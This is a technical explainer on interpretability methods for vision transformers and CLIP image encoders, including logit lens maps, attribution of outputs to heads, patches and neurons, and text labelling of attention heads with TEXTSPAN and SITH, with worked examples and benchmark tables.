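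Researchers can also apply the class head to weights, without an image. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector when active, and applying the head to that vector gives a logit for each class. The top classes for one neuron in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 were racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another neuron's were strawberry, pineapple, tray and banana, a grouping that seems to reflect how people photograph fruit. MLP output vectors matched class directions more closely than the corresponding attention vectors did, but attention blocks promoted the correct class earlier in the network and at more patches. In every model except the averaging one, the most active neurons in the late MLPs favoured the correct class more often on images that the model classified correctly. This is a correlation, and the team did not test whether removing the neurons changed the model's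 answers.

### A cat in a toilet

Prisma includes a version of the patch lens that draws an emoji for each patch's top class. In the best-known example, a cat sits in a toilet. After the last layer, the lens labels the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet, so the emojis form a rough segmentation map. The model's training did not include object outlines, and the last layer's patch tokens had no effect on the loss.

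The same display can show how the labels change with depth. In the early layers they are mostly unreadable. Just before block 9 the lens picks out an animal but labels it a dog, and "cat" does not appear until just before block 10. The network may represent "animal" before it represents the species, but the order could also come from ImageNet's classes. More than a hundred of them are dogs and only a few are domestic cats, so a vector that means something like "furry animal" could easily score highest on a dog class.

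### Inverted maps

A handful of photographs can't show how general this is. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested 25 classifiers on PartImageNet++, another set of photographs with outlined objects. For each image they computed the correct class's logit at every patch, then compared the average over the object with the average over the background. In 19 classifiers the object had the higher average in more than two thirds of images. In two the result was mixed, and in four the map was upside down:

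| Classifier | Images where the object scores higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary training | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| DINOv2-L with a class head added later | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S | 1.4% | 90.6% |

The two ViT-B/16 models have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, but the second was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. In DeiT-S, a small ViT with a different training recipe, the "cat" map would usually be brighter around the cat than on it. This inversion doesn't show that the model relies on the background. It also isn't a side effect of vector length, because it remained when Schaffer and colleagues compared only the vectors' directions.

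They explain how an accurate model can have an inverted map with a toy transformer that they solve exactly. The idea is easiest to see with simplified numbers. Suppose a patch contributes 4 points of evidence for "cat":

- It stores +4 along the cat direction, and the attention block multiplies by 1.
- It stores −4, and the block multiplies by −1.
- It stores 0.04, and the block multiplies by 100.

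The class token receives 4 in every case, so the answer and the training loss are identical. The lens skips the multiplication, so it gives +4, −4 or almost nothing. The proof shows that all three outcomes are possible in an optimal model, but it doesn't explain why DeiT-S ended up with −4. Experiments with small ViTs suggest that chance plays a part. In one CLIP-style setup, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced a normal map, an inverted one and an unreadable one.

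This limits how far the earlier findings generalize. Four of the model types that Vilas and colleagues studied are also among the 25, and all four scored at least 97.5%, so their study probably sampled from the high-scoring majority. The newer test is also easier to pass, because a cat patch can have a higher "cat" logit than the wall behind it and still rank "dog" first.

CLIP's image encoder has no class head, so Schaffer and colleagues projected each patch into the joint image-text space and compared it with the text vector for a prompt naming the object, such as "a photo of a cat". All 41 CLIP-style encoders they tried had inverted maps, in which the background scored higher than the object. In OpenAI's CLIP-L/14, the object outscored the background in 4.3% of images.

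### A list of 1,000 names

Even where the map is not inverted, the lens gives every patch, including blank wall, a label from ImageNet's list of classes. In Prisma's examples, it labels some children "abaya", a robe worn by women in parts of the Muslim world. Joseph suspected that the children's ethnicity had influenced the label. The lens labels the centre of a green apple "bagel", which may reflect only a round object with a dip in the middle, something ImageNet has no class for. A wrong label can therefore come from an error by the network or from a missing class, and the lens alone can't distinguish the two.

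DINO encoders have no list of classes, so someone has to train a head afterwards, as DINOv2's developers did with ImageNet labels. With those heads, the maps were normal for six of the eight DINOv2 models in the 2026 test and mixed for the two Large ones. In the second-to-last layer of the Large model without registers, maps for animals were inverted, while maps for other objects showed no clear pattern. DINOv2's heads expect the class token together with the average of all patches, so Schaffer and colleagues also trained simpler heads on the class token alone, and no model changed category. All these heads were trained after the encoder was finished. A class name from one of them shows that the information can be extracted, but the encoder itself may never have used the direction the head reads.

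Training more heads, for colours, textures or parts, would extend the vocabulary. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) object that it is unclear which features to choose, or how many. They avoid words by passing intermediate vectors from a large CLIP encoder to an image generator built to work with that encoder. With the residual stream as input, the generated pictures began to resemble the original photograph around layer 30 of 48. A picture can show much that a label like "tabby cat" leaves out. But the generator can add artefacts, as they acknowledge, so a convincing detail may not come from the vector.

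### Training a readout for each layer

In principle, a tuned lens could remedy both the unreadable early layers and the inverted maps. Its learned correction for each layer comes before the usual readout:

$$x \mapsto x + W_l x + b_l$$

The model stays frozen while training adjusts $W_l$ and $b_l$ so that the early prediction matches the final one. In a classifier with an inverted map, this correction could simply flip the sign, which would show that the object's patches already contained the class information.

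The obvious training target for the class token is the model's final answer, but patches have no good target. If a researcher trains the readout to predict the image's label from every patch, it will learn to predict "aeroplane" from blue sky, because sky and aeroplanes occur together. The map would then reflect that correlation whether or not the network uses it. Training the readout to match the patch's own last-layer logits is no better, because the network's training never gave those logits a meaning. The same problem arises in VLMs, where *LatentLens* (2026) reports little or no gain from a tuned lens on visual tokens.

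Vilas and colleagues compared the model's own head with trained linear classifiers as readouts in ViT-B/32. They trained a separate classifier for every layer and token position, with ten examples per class, and in some inner layers these classifiers predicted the class more accurately than the model's head did. The team then removed patches from the input in order of their scores and measured the model's accuracy. The trained classifiers' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. Scores derived from the model's own head predicted this much better. These scores estimated how much the class token's correct-class prediction would improve if it attended more to a given patch, so they were not plain logit lens values. Using them, the team could remove up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important, without reducing accuracy.

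## How can an image encoder's output be divided among its layers, heads and patches?

In a labelled classifier, direct logit attribution needs only one substitution: class scores take the place of word scores. The class head reads the class token's final vector, which is the sum of everything the layers have added at that position. Leaving the final normalisation aside for the moment, a component that adds the vector $f_c$ there contributes

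$$(w_{\text{tabby}} - w_{\text{banana}})\cdot f_c$$

to the lead of "tabby" over "banana", where each $w$ is that class's row in the class head's matrix.

In a Prisma demonstration with the classes tabby, collie and banana, the scores of the two animals begin to diverge from banana's at the eighth layer. Which layers look important depends on which classes are compared. The tabby score minus the banana score highlights layers that separate animals from fruit, so a researcher looking for the layers that separate cats from dogs has to use tabby minus collie.

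Attribution also avoids the problem that causes the inverted logit lens maps, because it starts from what the heads have already added to the class token, the only token the readout was trained on.

### CLIP's output as a sum of vectors

CLIP has no class head, but it has a convenient substitute. Its image encoder ends with a matrix $P$ that projects the class token's final vector into the joint space, where any caption has a vector too. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split the output into pieces. Since $P$ is linear, projecting a sum gives the same result as adding up the projections:

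$$M(I) = P z^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $M(I)$ is CLIP's vector for image $I$, and $z^0_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token's starting vector. In layer $l$, the attention block adds $a^l_{\text{cls}}$ to the class token and the MLP adds $m^l_{\text{cls}}$.

The attention terms divide further, because a block's output is a sum over heads and each head's output is a sum over positions. Let $z_i^{l-1}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, and let $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ be the value and output matrices of head $h$ multiplied together. The class token receives from position $i$, through that head,

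$$x_{i,l,h} = W_{VO}^{l,h}\left(\alpha_i^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}\right), \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,x_{i,l,h}$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to position $i$. The vector $c_{i,l,h}$ is the head's full contribution from that position, not just its weight, expressed in the joint space.

CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, and a 224-pixel image gives it 256 patches and a class token, so one photograph yields 98,688 of these vectors. Researchers therefore add them up along the directions they don't care about. Summing over positions gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one vector per patch. The dot product of any such vector with a caption's vector is that part's share of the match between image and caption. (CLIP actually compares vectors by cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the image vector. The length is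 the same for every caption, so it can't change which caption wins.)

The phrase "the contribution of a patch" is slightly misleading, because by the late layers the vector $z_i^{l-1}$ at the position of patch $i$ also contains information from elsewhere in the image. For example, if a patch of sky has become a high-norm token, its contribution may reflect an aeroplane elsewhere in the image. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, note of their own version of the method that the token in the formula is the one entering the component, not the one in the original image.

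### Fixing the normalisation

Many versions of CLIP apply layer normalisation just before $P$, and normalisation is not linear. It can be rearranged into a scaling and an offset:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right]\odot x \;-\; \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right]$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are computed from the coordinates of $x$, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treat them as fixed. This makes the first bracket a fixed scaling, which they fold into $P$, and the second a fixed vector, which they divide equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$.

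With these two steps, the pieces add up to the model's real output for that image, but they are not predictions of what would happen if a piece were removed. Suppose two components add 6 and 2 along some direction, and the standard deviation in the real run is 2. Attribution divides by that standard deviation and gives them 3 and 1. If removing the first component lowered the standard deviation to 1, a fresh run would give the second component 2, not 1. The equal split of the offset is also a convention, and under it a head that contributed nothing would still receive a share.

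The normalisation before each attention block is easier to handle. It acts on each position separately, so we only need to replace $z_i^{l-1}$ in the formula with its normalised version.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the joint space has two dimensions and the encoder has three components. Head A adds (2, 0), head B adds (0, 1) and an MLP adds (1, 1), so the image vector is (3, 2). The captions "cat" and "dog" have the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

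| Component | Adds | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| MLP | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

The model classifies the image as "dog", but without head B the image vector would be (3, 1) and "cat" would win by 3.0 to 2.6. Head B matters this much even though it contributes the least to the "dog" score, 0.8 of the 3.4 points, because it adds nothing to "cat". Head A contributes more to "dog" than head B does, but it adds even more to "cat". This is why the last column is usually more useful than the "dog" column alone.

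Setting head B to zero may still exaggerate its role. Suppose it adds about (0, 0.9) to every photograph's vector. Then most of its push towards "dog" doesn't depend on this picture. Mean ablation corrects for this by replacing the component's output with its average over a dataset. Here the image vector becomes (3, 1.9) and "dog" still scores higher, 3.32 to 3.0, so head B supplied little information about this particular animal.

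### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean ablation to three OpenCLIP encoders, using averages over ImageNet's validation images, and measured how well the encoders still classified those images. They altered only the direct terms in the sum, so the MLPs still fed the later layers as usual.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Direct MLP terms averaged | Class token's term averaged | Both averaged |
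|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Replacing the direct contributions of all 24 MLPs in ViT-L/14 with their averages lowers accuracy by just over one percentage point. The class token's term, which is what the token receives by attending to itself, matters about as little, so nearly everything specific to the image comes from the patches through attention. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), a follow-up on single neurons, describes the direct MLP terms as close to constant, which explains why averages can replace them.

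The team averaged the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell drastically. In ViT-L/14, those four layers contain 64 heads, few enough for a researcher to examine one at a time and try to label with text.

This concentration is not a general property of image encoders. Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a procedure that finds the terms of the sum automatically. It starts at the output and works backwards through the recorded computation, splitting every sum it meets and stopping at the first non-linear step on each branch. That let them treat architectures with pooling or windowed attention, for which a derivation by hand is tedious. They then averaged layers cumulatively from the last one backwards in six encoders:

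- In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet quickly dropped to zero.
- In DeiT, the original DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers.
- In MaxViT, the deepest of them, averaging the last four layers made almost no difference.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that encoders trained on ImageNet store features for this task redundantly across layers. Labels can't explain this, since DINO learned from ImageNet's images without them. A match between training and test images might explain it, because the four encoders with the gradual decline are also the four trained on the same kind of photograph as the test images. Testing the encoders on other images would help distinguish this explanation from one based on ImageNet training itself. Either way, a researcher who looks only at the last four layers of a DeiT will miss much of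 the direct effect.

### When the sum breaks down

The output of CLIP-ResNet, which is built from convolutions and is not a transformer, can't be divided into a sum of layer outputs. Its layers also add their outputs to a running total, but a ReLU after each addition turns negative numbers into zero. For example, if the total is 3 and a layer adds −5, the ReLU changes the result from −2 to 0. If the next layer adds 4, the total becomes 4, although the original amounts add up to 2.

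Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied part of the method to CLIP-ResNet. The model ends with an attention layer that pools the image's positions into a single vector, and the computation after the last ReLU is additive if the attention weights are held fixed. This let them divide the output among pairs of one neuron in the last convolutional block and one head in the pooling layer.

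Neuron-head pairs were easier to approximate with a single direction than whole neurons were. In the RN50x16 encoder, replacing each pair's contribution with one fixed direction, scaled for each image, left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9%. Keeping the most important 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about 5%. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pairing with one head responded mostly to butterflies on clothing. The pairs still sometimes mixed unrelated concepts, and the analysis does not cover anything before the last block.

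### Do patch contributions outline the object?

Gandelsman and colleagues turn the decomposition into a map of the image by summing each patch's vector over layers and heads, then taking its dot product with the embedding of a caption such as "An image of a dog". They subtract the average map over all ImageNet class names to remove whatever a patch adds regardless of the caption. Subtracting the map for "cat" from the map for "dog" shows which regions favour one answer over the other, as in the last column of the worked example.

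They tested these maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, using a threshold to divide each map into foreground and background. The main score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area shared by the predicted and drawn regions divided by the total area they cover, then averaged. Patch contributions scored 54.50, compared with 43.83 for raw attention, 40.64 for attention rollout, and 47.47 for a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention with gradients.

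The gap of more than ten points over raw attention is good evidence that the content a head moves matters as well as its attention weight. Including the value and output matrices probably also explains why these maps are not inverted, unlike the logit lens maps of CLIP-style encoders.

Several methods have since scored higher. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly the caption's score would respond to a small change in each attention weight, discards negative responses, and averages over heads and layers. It scored 58.66 with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) scored 71.04 with Flux, a transformer that generates images from text. It passes words such as "dog" and "sky" through Flux's attention layers alongside the image, without letting the words affect the image, and compares the attention outputs for the words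 with those for the patches.

The scores are harder to compare than they look, because the older methods don't keep the same score from one paper to the next:

| mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation | Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023 | Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024 | Bousselham and colleagues | Helbling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contributions | 54.50 | 58.1 | 40.26 | 54.50 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 47.47 | 49.1 | 47.47 | 61.95 |
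| Raw attention | 43.83 | 49.8 | 43.83 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 40.64 | 42.6 | 40.64 | 55.42 |
| The paper's own new method | – | 59.0 | 58.66 | 71.04 |

In the last column, Chefer and colleagues' method beats patch contributions, reversing the original ranking. The drop to 40.26 in Bousselham and colleagues' rerun probably comes from their choice of threshold. Mean average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 81.4 in their rerun and 81.61 in the original test, so the maps seem to have ranked the patches about equally well both times. ConceptAttention's score is no more stable. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists it at 57.14, against 60.22 for a new CLIP-based method.

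Patch contributions perform poorly when there are many possible labels or several kinds of object in the image. On OpenImagesV7, which has 5,827 labels, they scored 9.44 with the ViT-B/16 and 23.74 with a much larger encoder, while LeGrad scored between 46 and 49 at every encoder size. On photographs with several kinds of object, they scored 38.10, compared with 51.39 for ConceptAttention.

The outline of an object, however, is only a stand-in for the regions CLIP uses. A model may recognise a dog by its face, in which case a faithful map would leave out the body and lose points. The most accurate outlines in the table come from Flux, so they are not evidence of how CLIP works. Bousselham and colleagues also tested which regions the model uses more directly, by covering image regions in order of their scores and measuring the loss of accuracy. LeGrad and patch contributions, which differed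 by 18 points in segmentation, did about equally well when the highest-scoring regions were covered first, and LeGrad was slightly better in the opposite order.

### Neurons that work through later heads

CLIP may depend on its MLPs more than the ablation results suggest. Replacing every direct MLP term with its average lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but this leaves the MLPs' indirect effects in place. An MLP also adds to the patch tokens, and this can change the answer when a later head moves the added information to the class token. Direct attribution then assigns the whole amount to the head.

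Gandelsman and colleagues' 2024 paper follows this route for single neurons. A neuron $n$ in the MLP of layer $l$ has an activation $p_i^{l,n}$ at each position and a fixed output vector $w^{l,n}$. Its effect through later heads takes three steps:

1. At position $i$, the neuron adds $p_i^{l,n}w^{l,n}$ to the residual stream.
2. Head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ multiplies this by its attention weight and its matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$, and adds the result to the class token.
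3. The matrix $P$ projects it into the joint space.

Adding up all positions, heads and later layers gives the neuron's second-order effect:

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right)$$

The second bracket contains only weights, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every image. In practice, the researcher must also fix the mean and standard deviation of each layer normalisation on the route at their values from the real run, as before.

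In the worked example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one patch, head B gives this patch a weight of 0.3, and head B and $P$ map the neuron's output vector to (0, 1). The neuron then supplies 2 × 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.6), more than half of head B's contribution of (0, 1). Through head B, the neuron adds 0.48 to "dog" and nothing to "cat", though its direct effect is zero.

The experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. Replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their average did the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before and among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. So a good part of what the late heads contribute to the output comes from neurons shortly before them. In ViT-L/14 the damage was smaller and spread over more layers.

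Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and replacing its effect on the other images with its average barely changed accuracy. Replacing each neuron's effect with one fixed direction, scaled for each image, also made a negligible difference. These directions lie in the joint image-text space, so captions can describe them. A single neuron often matched unrelated things, such as yachts and convertible cars.

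An alternative is to replace the neurons' activations with their averages and let the rest of the network run. This captures every route to the output, yet it reduced accuracy less. In layer 9, accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 29.6% when only the second-order effects were averaged. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, a tendency of later components to make up for a missing one. The 29.6% figure is therefore more useful for judging how much of the normal answer passes through these neurons, and the 52.3% figure for judging how well the network performs without them.

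A further experiment used the neuron directions to generate images that CLIP would misclassify. For pairs of classes such as dog and deer, the team picked the 100 neurons that most shifted CLIP's output from one class toward the other, collected words that matched those neurons, and had an image generator draw the correct animal together with the things those words named. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the neurons were chosen at random and 6.3 when the words came from the ordinary ablation. The averages for the four other pairs were only 5.3 to 8.0, but random neurons never averaged more than 1.3. The neurons' effects evidently correspond to something CLIP responds to in new images, though they give only weak control over its answers.

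Second-order effects still leave out part of what neurons do. The formula holds attention weights fixed at their values from the real run, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect in making a later head attend to the dog. It also leaves out routes through a second MLP and cases where one neuron determines whether another becomes active. Each additional step multiplies the number of routes. Partly for this reason, Balasubramanian and colleagues kept to direct contributions, although their procedure could in principle list the longer routes.

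## Can those parts be described in words?

In CLIP, those parts can in principle be described in words, because each head's projected contribution lies in the same joint space as the captions. Comparing that contribution with a sentence shows how far the head moved one photograph's vector towards that sentence. To describe the head itself, a researcher has to look at its contributions to thousands of photographs.

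A head that adds the same vector for every image carries no information about the image, even if that vector closely matches some caption. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, TEXTSPAN, that searches for the descriptions along which a head's output varies most from image to image.

### How TEXTSPAN works

The algorithm starts with a head's contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ to $K$ images and a pool of candidate descriptions. It first projects each description's vector onto the space that the head's outputs span, which discards anything the head cannot write. Then it repeats three steps:

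1. Take the dot product of each description with each $c_k$, and score the description by the variance of these products over the images.
2. Keep the description with the highest score. Call its vector $r$.
3. Remove the direction $r$ from every head output and every description:

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{c_k\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

The aim is a set of descriptions $\mathcal T$ that together explain as much of the head's variance as possible:

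$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-\bar c)\right\|^2$$

where $\bar c$ is the head's average output. Principal component analysis would find the best directions exactly, but they would have no names. With a fixed list of named directions there is no exact formula, so TEXTSPAN picks them one at a time.

The third step prevents near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

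| Candidate | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 9 | already chosen |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

"Crimson" comes second in the first round only because it overlaps with "red". After the removal of "red", "round" wins.

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TEXTSPAN on all 64 heads in the last four attention layers of ViT-L/14, where most of the direct effect lies. The pool held 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. Some heads produced strikingly uniform lists:

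| Head | Among its top descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | charcoal gray, sepia, red | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects, four people, the number 3 | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | Place |
| Layer 21, head 3 | precise timekeeping, Canadian lakes, Andorra | None obvious |

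### How much do the descriptions capture?

To test the descriptions, the team replaced each late head's output with its projection onto that head's 60 descriptions, and the rest of the sum with averages. CLIP still classified 72.77% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact encoder.

This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because a head in ViT-L/14 can write in only 64 independent directions. Sixty different directions within that space will preserve most of its output, whatever they are called. Comparing meaningful sentences with arbitrary directions in shorter lists is a better test. At every list size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences about ImageNet's classes did better still with short lists, but at 60 descriptions the two pools were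 about equal.

Heat maps provide a separate check. A head's contribution can be split by image patch, so the team could see which parts of a photograph pushed the output towards a chosen description. For one head associated with places, the strongest description of one photograph was that it was taken in Paris, and the patches responsible were on the Eiffel Tower. The labels also matched the results of image searches that used no text. When the team searched for similar photographs using only one head's output, the search with a colour head returned other black-and-white objects, and the search with a counting head returned other pictures with two objects. These are selected examples, but they make it unlikely that the clearest labels are accidents of wording.

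### Removing the heads for place

A label is more useful if it predicts the effect of removing the attention head. In the Waterbirds dataset, cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds appear on backgrounds of water or land. Classifiers often rely on the background, so they do badly on landbirds over water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

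Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to encode place, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
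| Place heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the place heads raised worst-group accuracy more than removing random heads in all three encoders, even though the comparison favours the random heads by keeping only their best run. But one random removal gained ten points in ViT-L/14, so a rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that a head's label is correct.

The gain in ViT-H/14 was probably small because the encoder had a bias towards "landbird" that didn't come from the background, not because the wrong heads were chosen. Removing background information can't correct such a bias. The unchanged encoder classified 96.4% of landbirds on land correctly but only 69.8% of waterbirds on water, even though the background favoured the right answer in both cases. Removing the place heads raised accuracy for landbirds on water from 71.0% to 87.9%, but lowered it for waterbirds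 on water to 62.3%.

### What a label leaves open

Many of the 64 heads have no clear role. One head's list combines a bowl, a bottle and a laptop with "Nostalgic pathways". Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or the head may make sense only together with others. TEXTSPAN can't distinguish between these.

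The pool also influences the successes. After seeing the first results, the team asked ChatGPT for more sentences about the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. The added sentences give a colour head better descriptions, but they also make a list of five colours more likely than a list of five kinds of weather. A head can't be labelled with a category that is missing from the pool.

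Even an accurate label describes only part of a head's output. The published lists show five of 60 descriptions, and a head may vary along many other directions. TEXTSPAN scores variance, so the label "An image with dogs" means that the head's output varies along the dog direction from one photograph to the next. The label doesn't show that the head detects dogs, or that a particular classification depends on the head.

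### The modality gap

The modality gap also complicates comparing head outputs with captions. Even after training, CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space, as Liang and colleagues described in 2022. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) describe the two regions as cones and warn that the gap can stop a direction in the image encoder from lining up with the right words.

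The gap does little harm when CLIP chooses between captions, because all captions are on the same side of it. It matters more for labelling. If $\mu$ is the average text vector, the match between a head's output $c$ and a description $t$ splits into

$$c\cdot t = c\cdot\mu + c\cdot(t-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every description and has nothing to do with what $t$ means.

TEXTSPAN uses variance, which avoids part of the problem because adding a constant vector to all of a head's outputs leaves the variance unchanged. But every candidate still contains $\mu$. If a head's output varies along $\mu$, every description will score well in the first round, and the winner's score may have little to do with its own meaning. Later rounds should be less affected because removing the winner also removes much of $\mu$.

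Gentile and colleagues correct for the gap by subtracting the average image vector from the directions they want to label and the average text vector from the descriptions, then rescaling everything to unit length. This makes the centres of the two regions coincide, though their shapes may still differ.

### Encoders without a text partner

DINO, Swin and most other image encoders have no joint space with text. The automatic procedure of Balasubramanian and colleagues divides their outputs into components, but the resulting vectors match no captions. To label them, the team trained a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component $c_i$, so that the mapped components add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

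$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[1-\cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\left\|f_i^\top f_i-I\right\|_F$$

The first term rewards agreement with CLIP. With that term alone, a map could shrink a component's main signal and enlarge a trivial one as long as the total came out right. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require longer vectors to stay longer after mapping, both within a component and between components. They prove that only rotations and reflections, all scaled by the same constant, meet this requirement. The second term pushes the maps towards that form without strictly enforcing it.

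The alignment with CLIP can be checked on DeiT because DeiT's class head supplies names. TEXTSPAN found each component's ten main ImageNet classes twice, once with DeiT's class head and once through CLIP. One shared map for all components recovered 8% of the class names exactly. Separate maps recovered 15.5%, and adding the rotation term raised this to 18.5%. Random picks from the 1,000 classes would match about 1% of the time, so the alignment preserves some information. Even in the best case, more than 80% of the names differ, though some of the mismatches are near-synonyms.

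The alignment can also import associations from CLIP. Suppose a DINO head responds to upright brown and green stripes. In ImageNet's photographs, such stripes might occur mostly in forests, and CLIP's vectors for those photographs point towards "forest". The map that best reproduces CLIP would label the head "forest", even if the head responds just as strongly to a striped curtain. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't prevent this, because a rotation can turn any direction towards any word.

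Balasubramanian and colleagues have one good argument that the specialisation itself is real. They used the alignment to choose components for a feature such as pattern, then searched for similar photographs in the encoder's own space, so CLIP helped to select the components but did not produce the matches. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components returned leopards and the fabric components returned other glossy bags. The evidence is again a set of examples, and the team adjusted the number of components for each image.

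In these encoders, several components often encode the same feature. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components respond weakly to every feature, but together they encode the features well. The team therefore ranks components rather than labelling each with a feature. To score a component for "location", they take text vectors for words such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measure how closely the component's output follows the encoder's whole output along those vectors. The ranking of components correlated at 0.68 to 0.85 with one based on CLIP's own scores for the images. Both rankings depend on the same alignment, though, so their agreement doesn't show that the alignment is correct.

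Removing the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six encoders. It rose from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, but only from 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2, which had little room to improve. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not compare these gains with those from random removals, a serious omission given the ten-point gain from random removal in ViT-L/14. Removing the location components also lowered CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds over water from 92.0% to 81.4%.

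### Labels from weights alone

TEXTSPAN can describe only what a head does on the photographs used in the analysis. If none of them contains writing, a head that responds to letters will seem to have no role. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), by Gentile and colleagues, avoids this problem because it derives its labels from the head's weights.

Whatever a head moves passes through the combined value and output matrix $W_{VO}$. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple operations, 64 per head in ViT-L/14:

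$$W_{VO}\,z=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot z)\,v_i$$

For each $i$, the head measures how much of the reading direction $u_i$ the incoming vector $z$ contains, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $v_i$. SITH labels each writing direction in three steps:

1. Project $v_i$ into the joint space and correct for the modality gap.
2. Choose the closest concept from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases.
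3. Add further concepts, usually until there are five, whose positive combination approximates $v_i$. Each new concept has to match the part still unexplained and also resemble the concepts already chosen.

SITH's results are finer than TEXTSPAN's. In head 7 of layer 22, TEXTSPAN finds all four seasons, while SITH's strongest direction is for winter. Both methods also link head 4 of layer 20 to pairs. Their agreement is reassuring because TEXTSPAN starts from photographs and SITH from weights, though both rely on CLIP's text encoder for the words.

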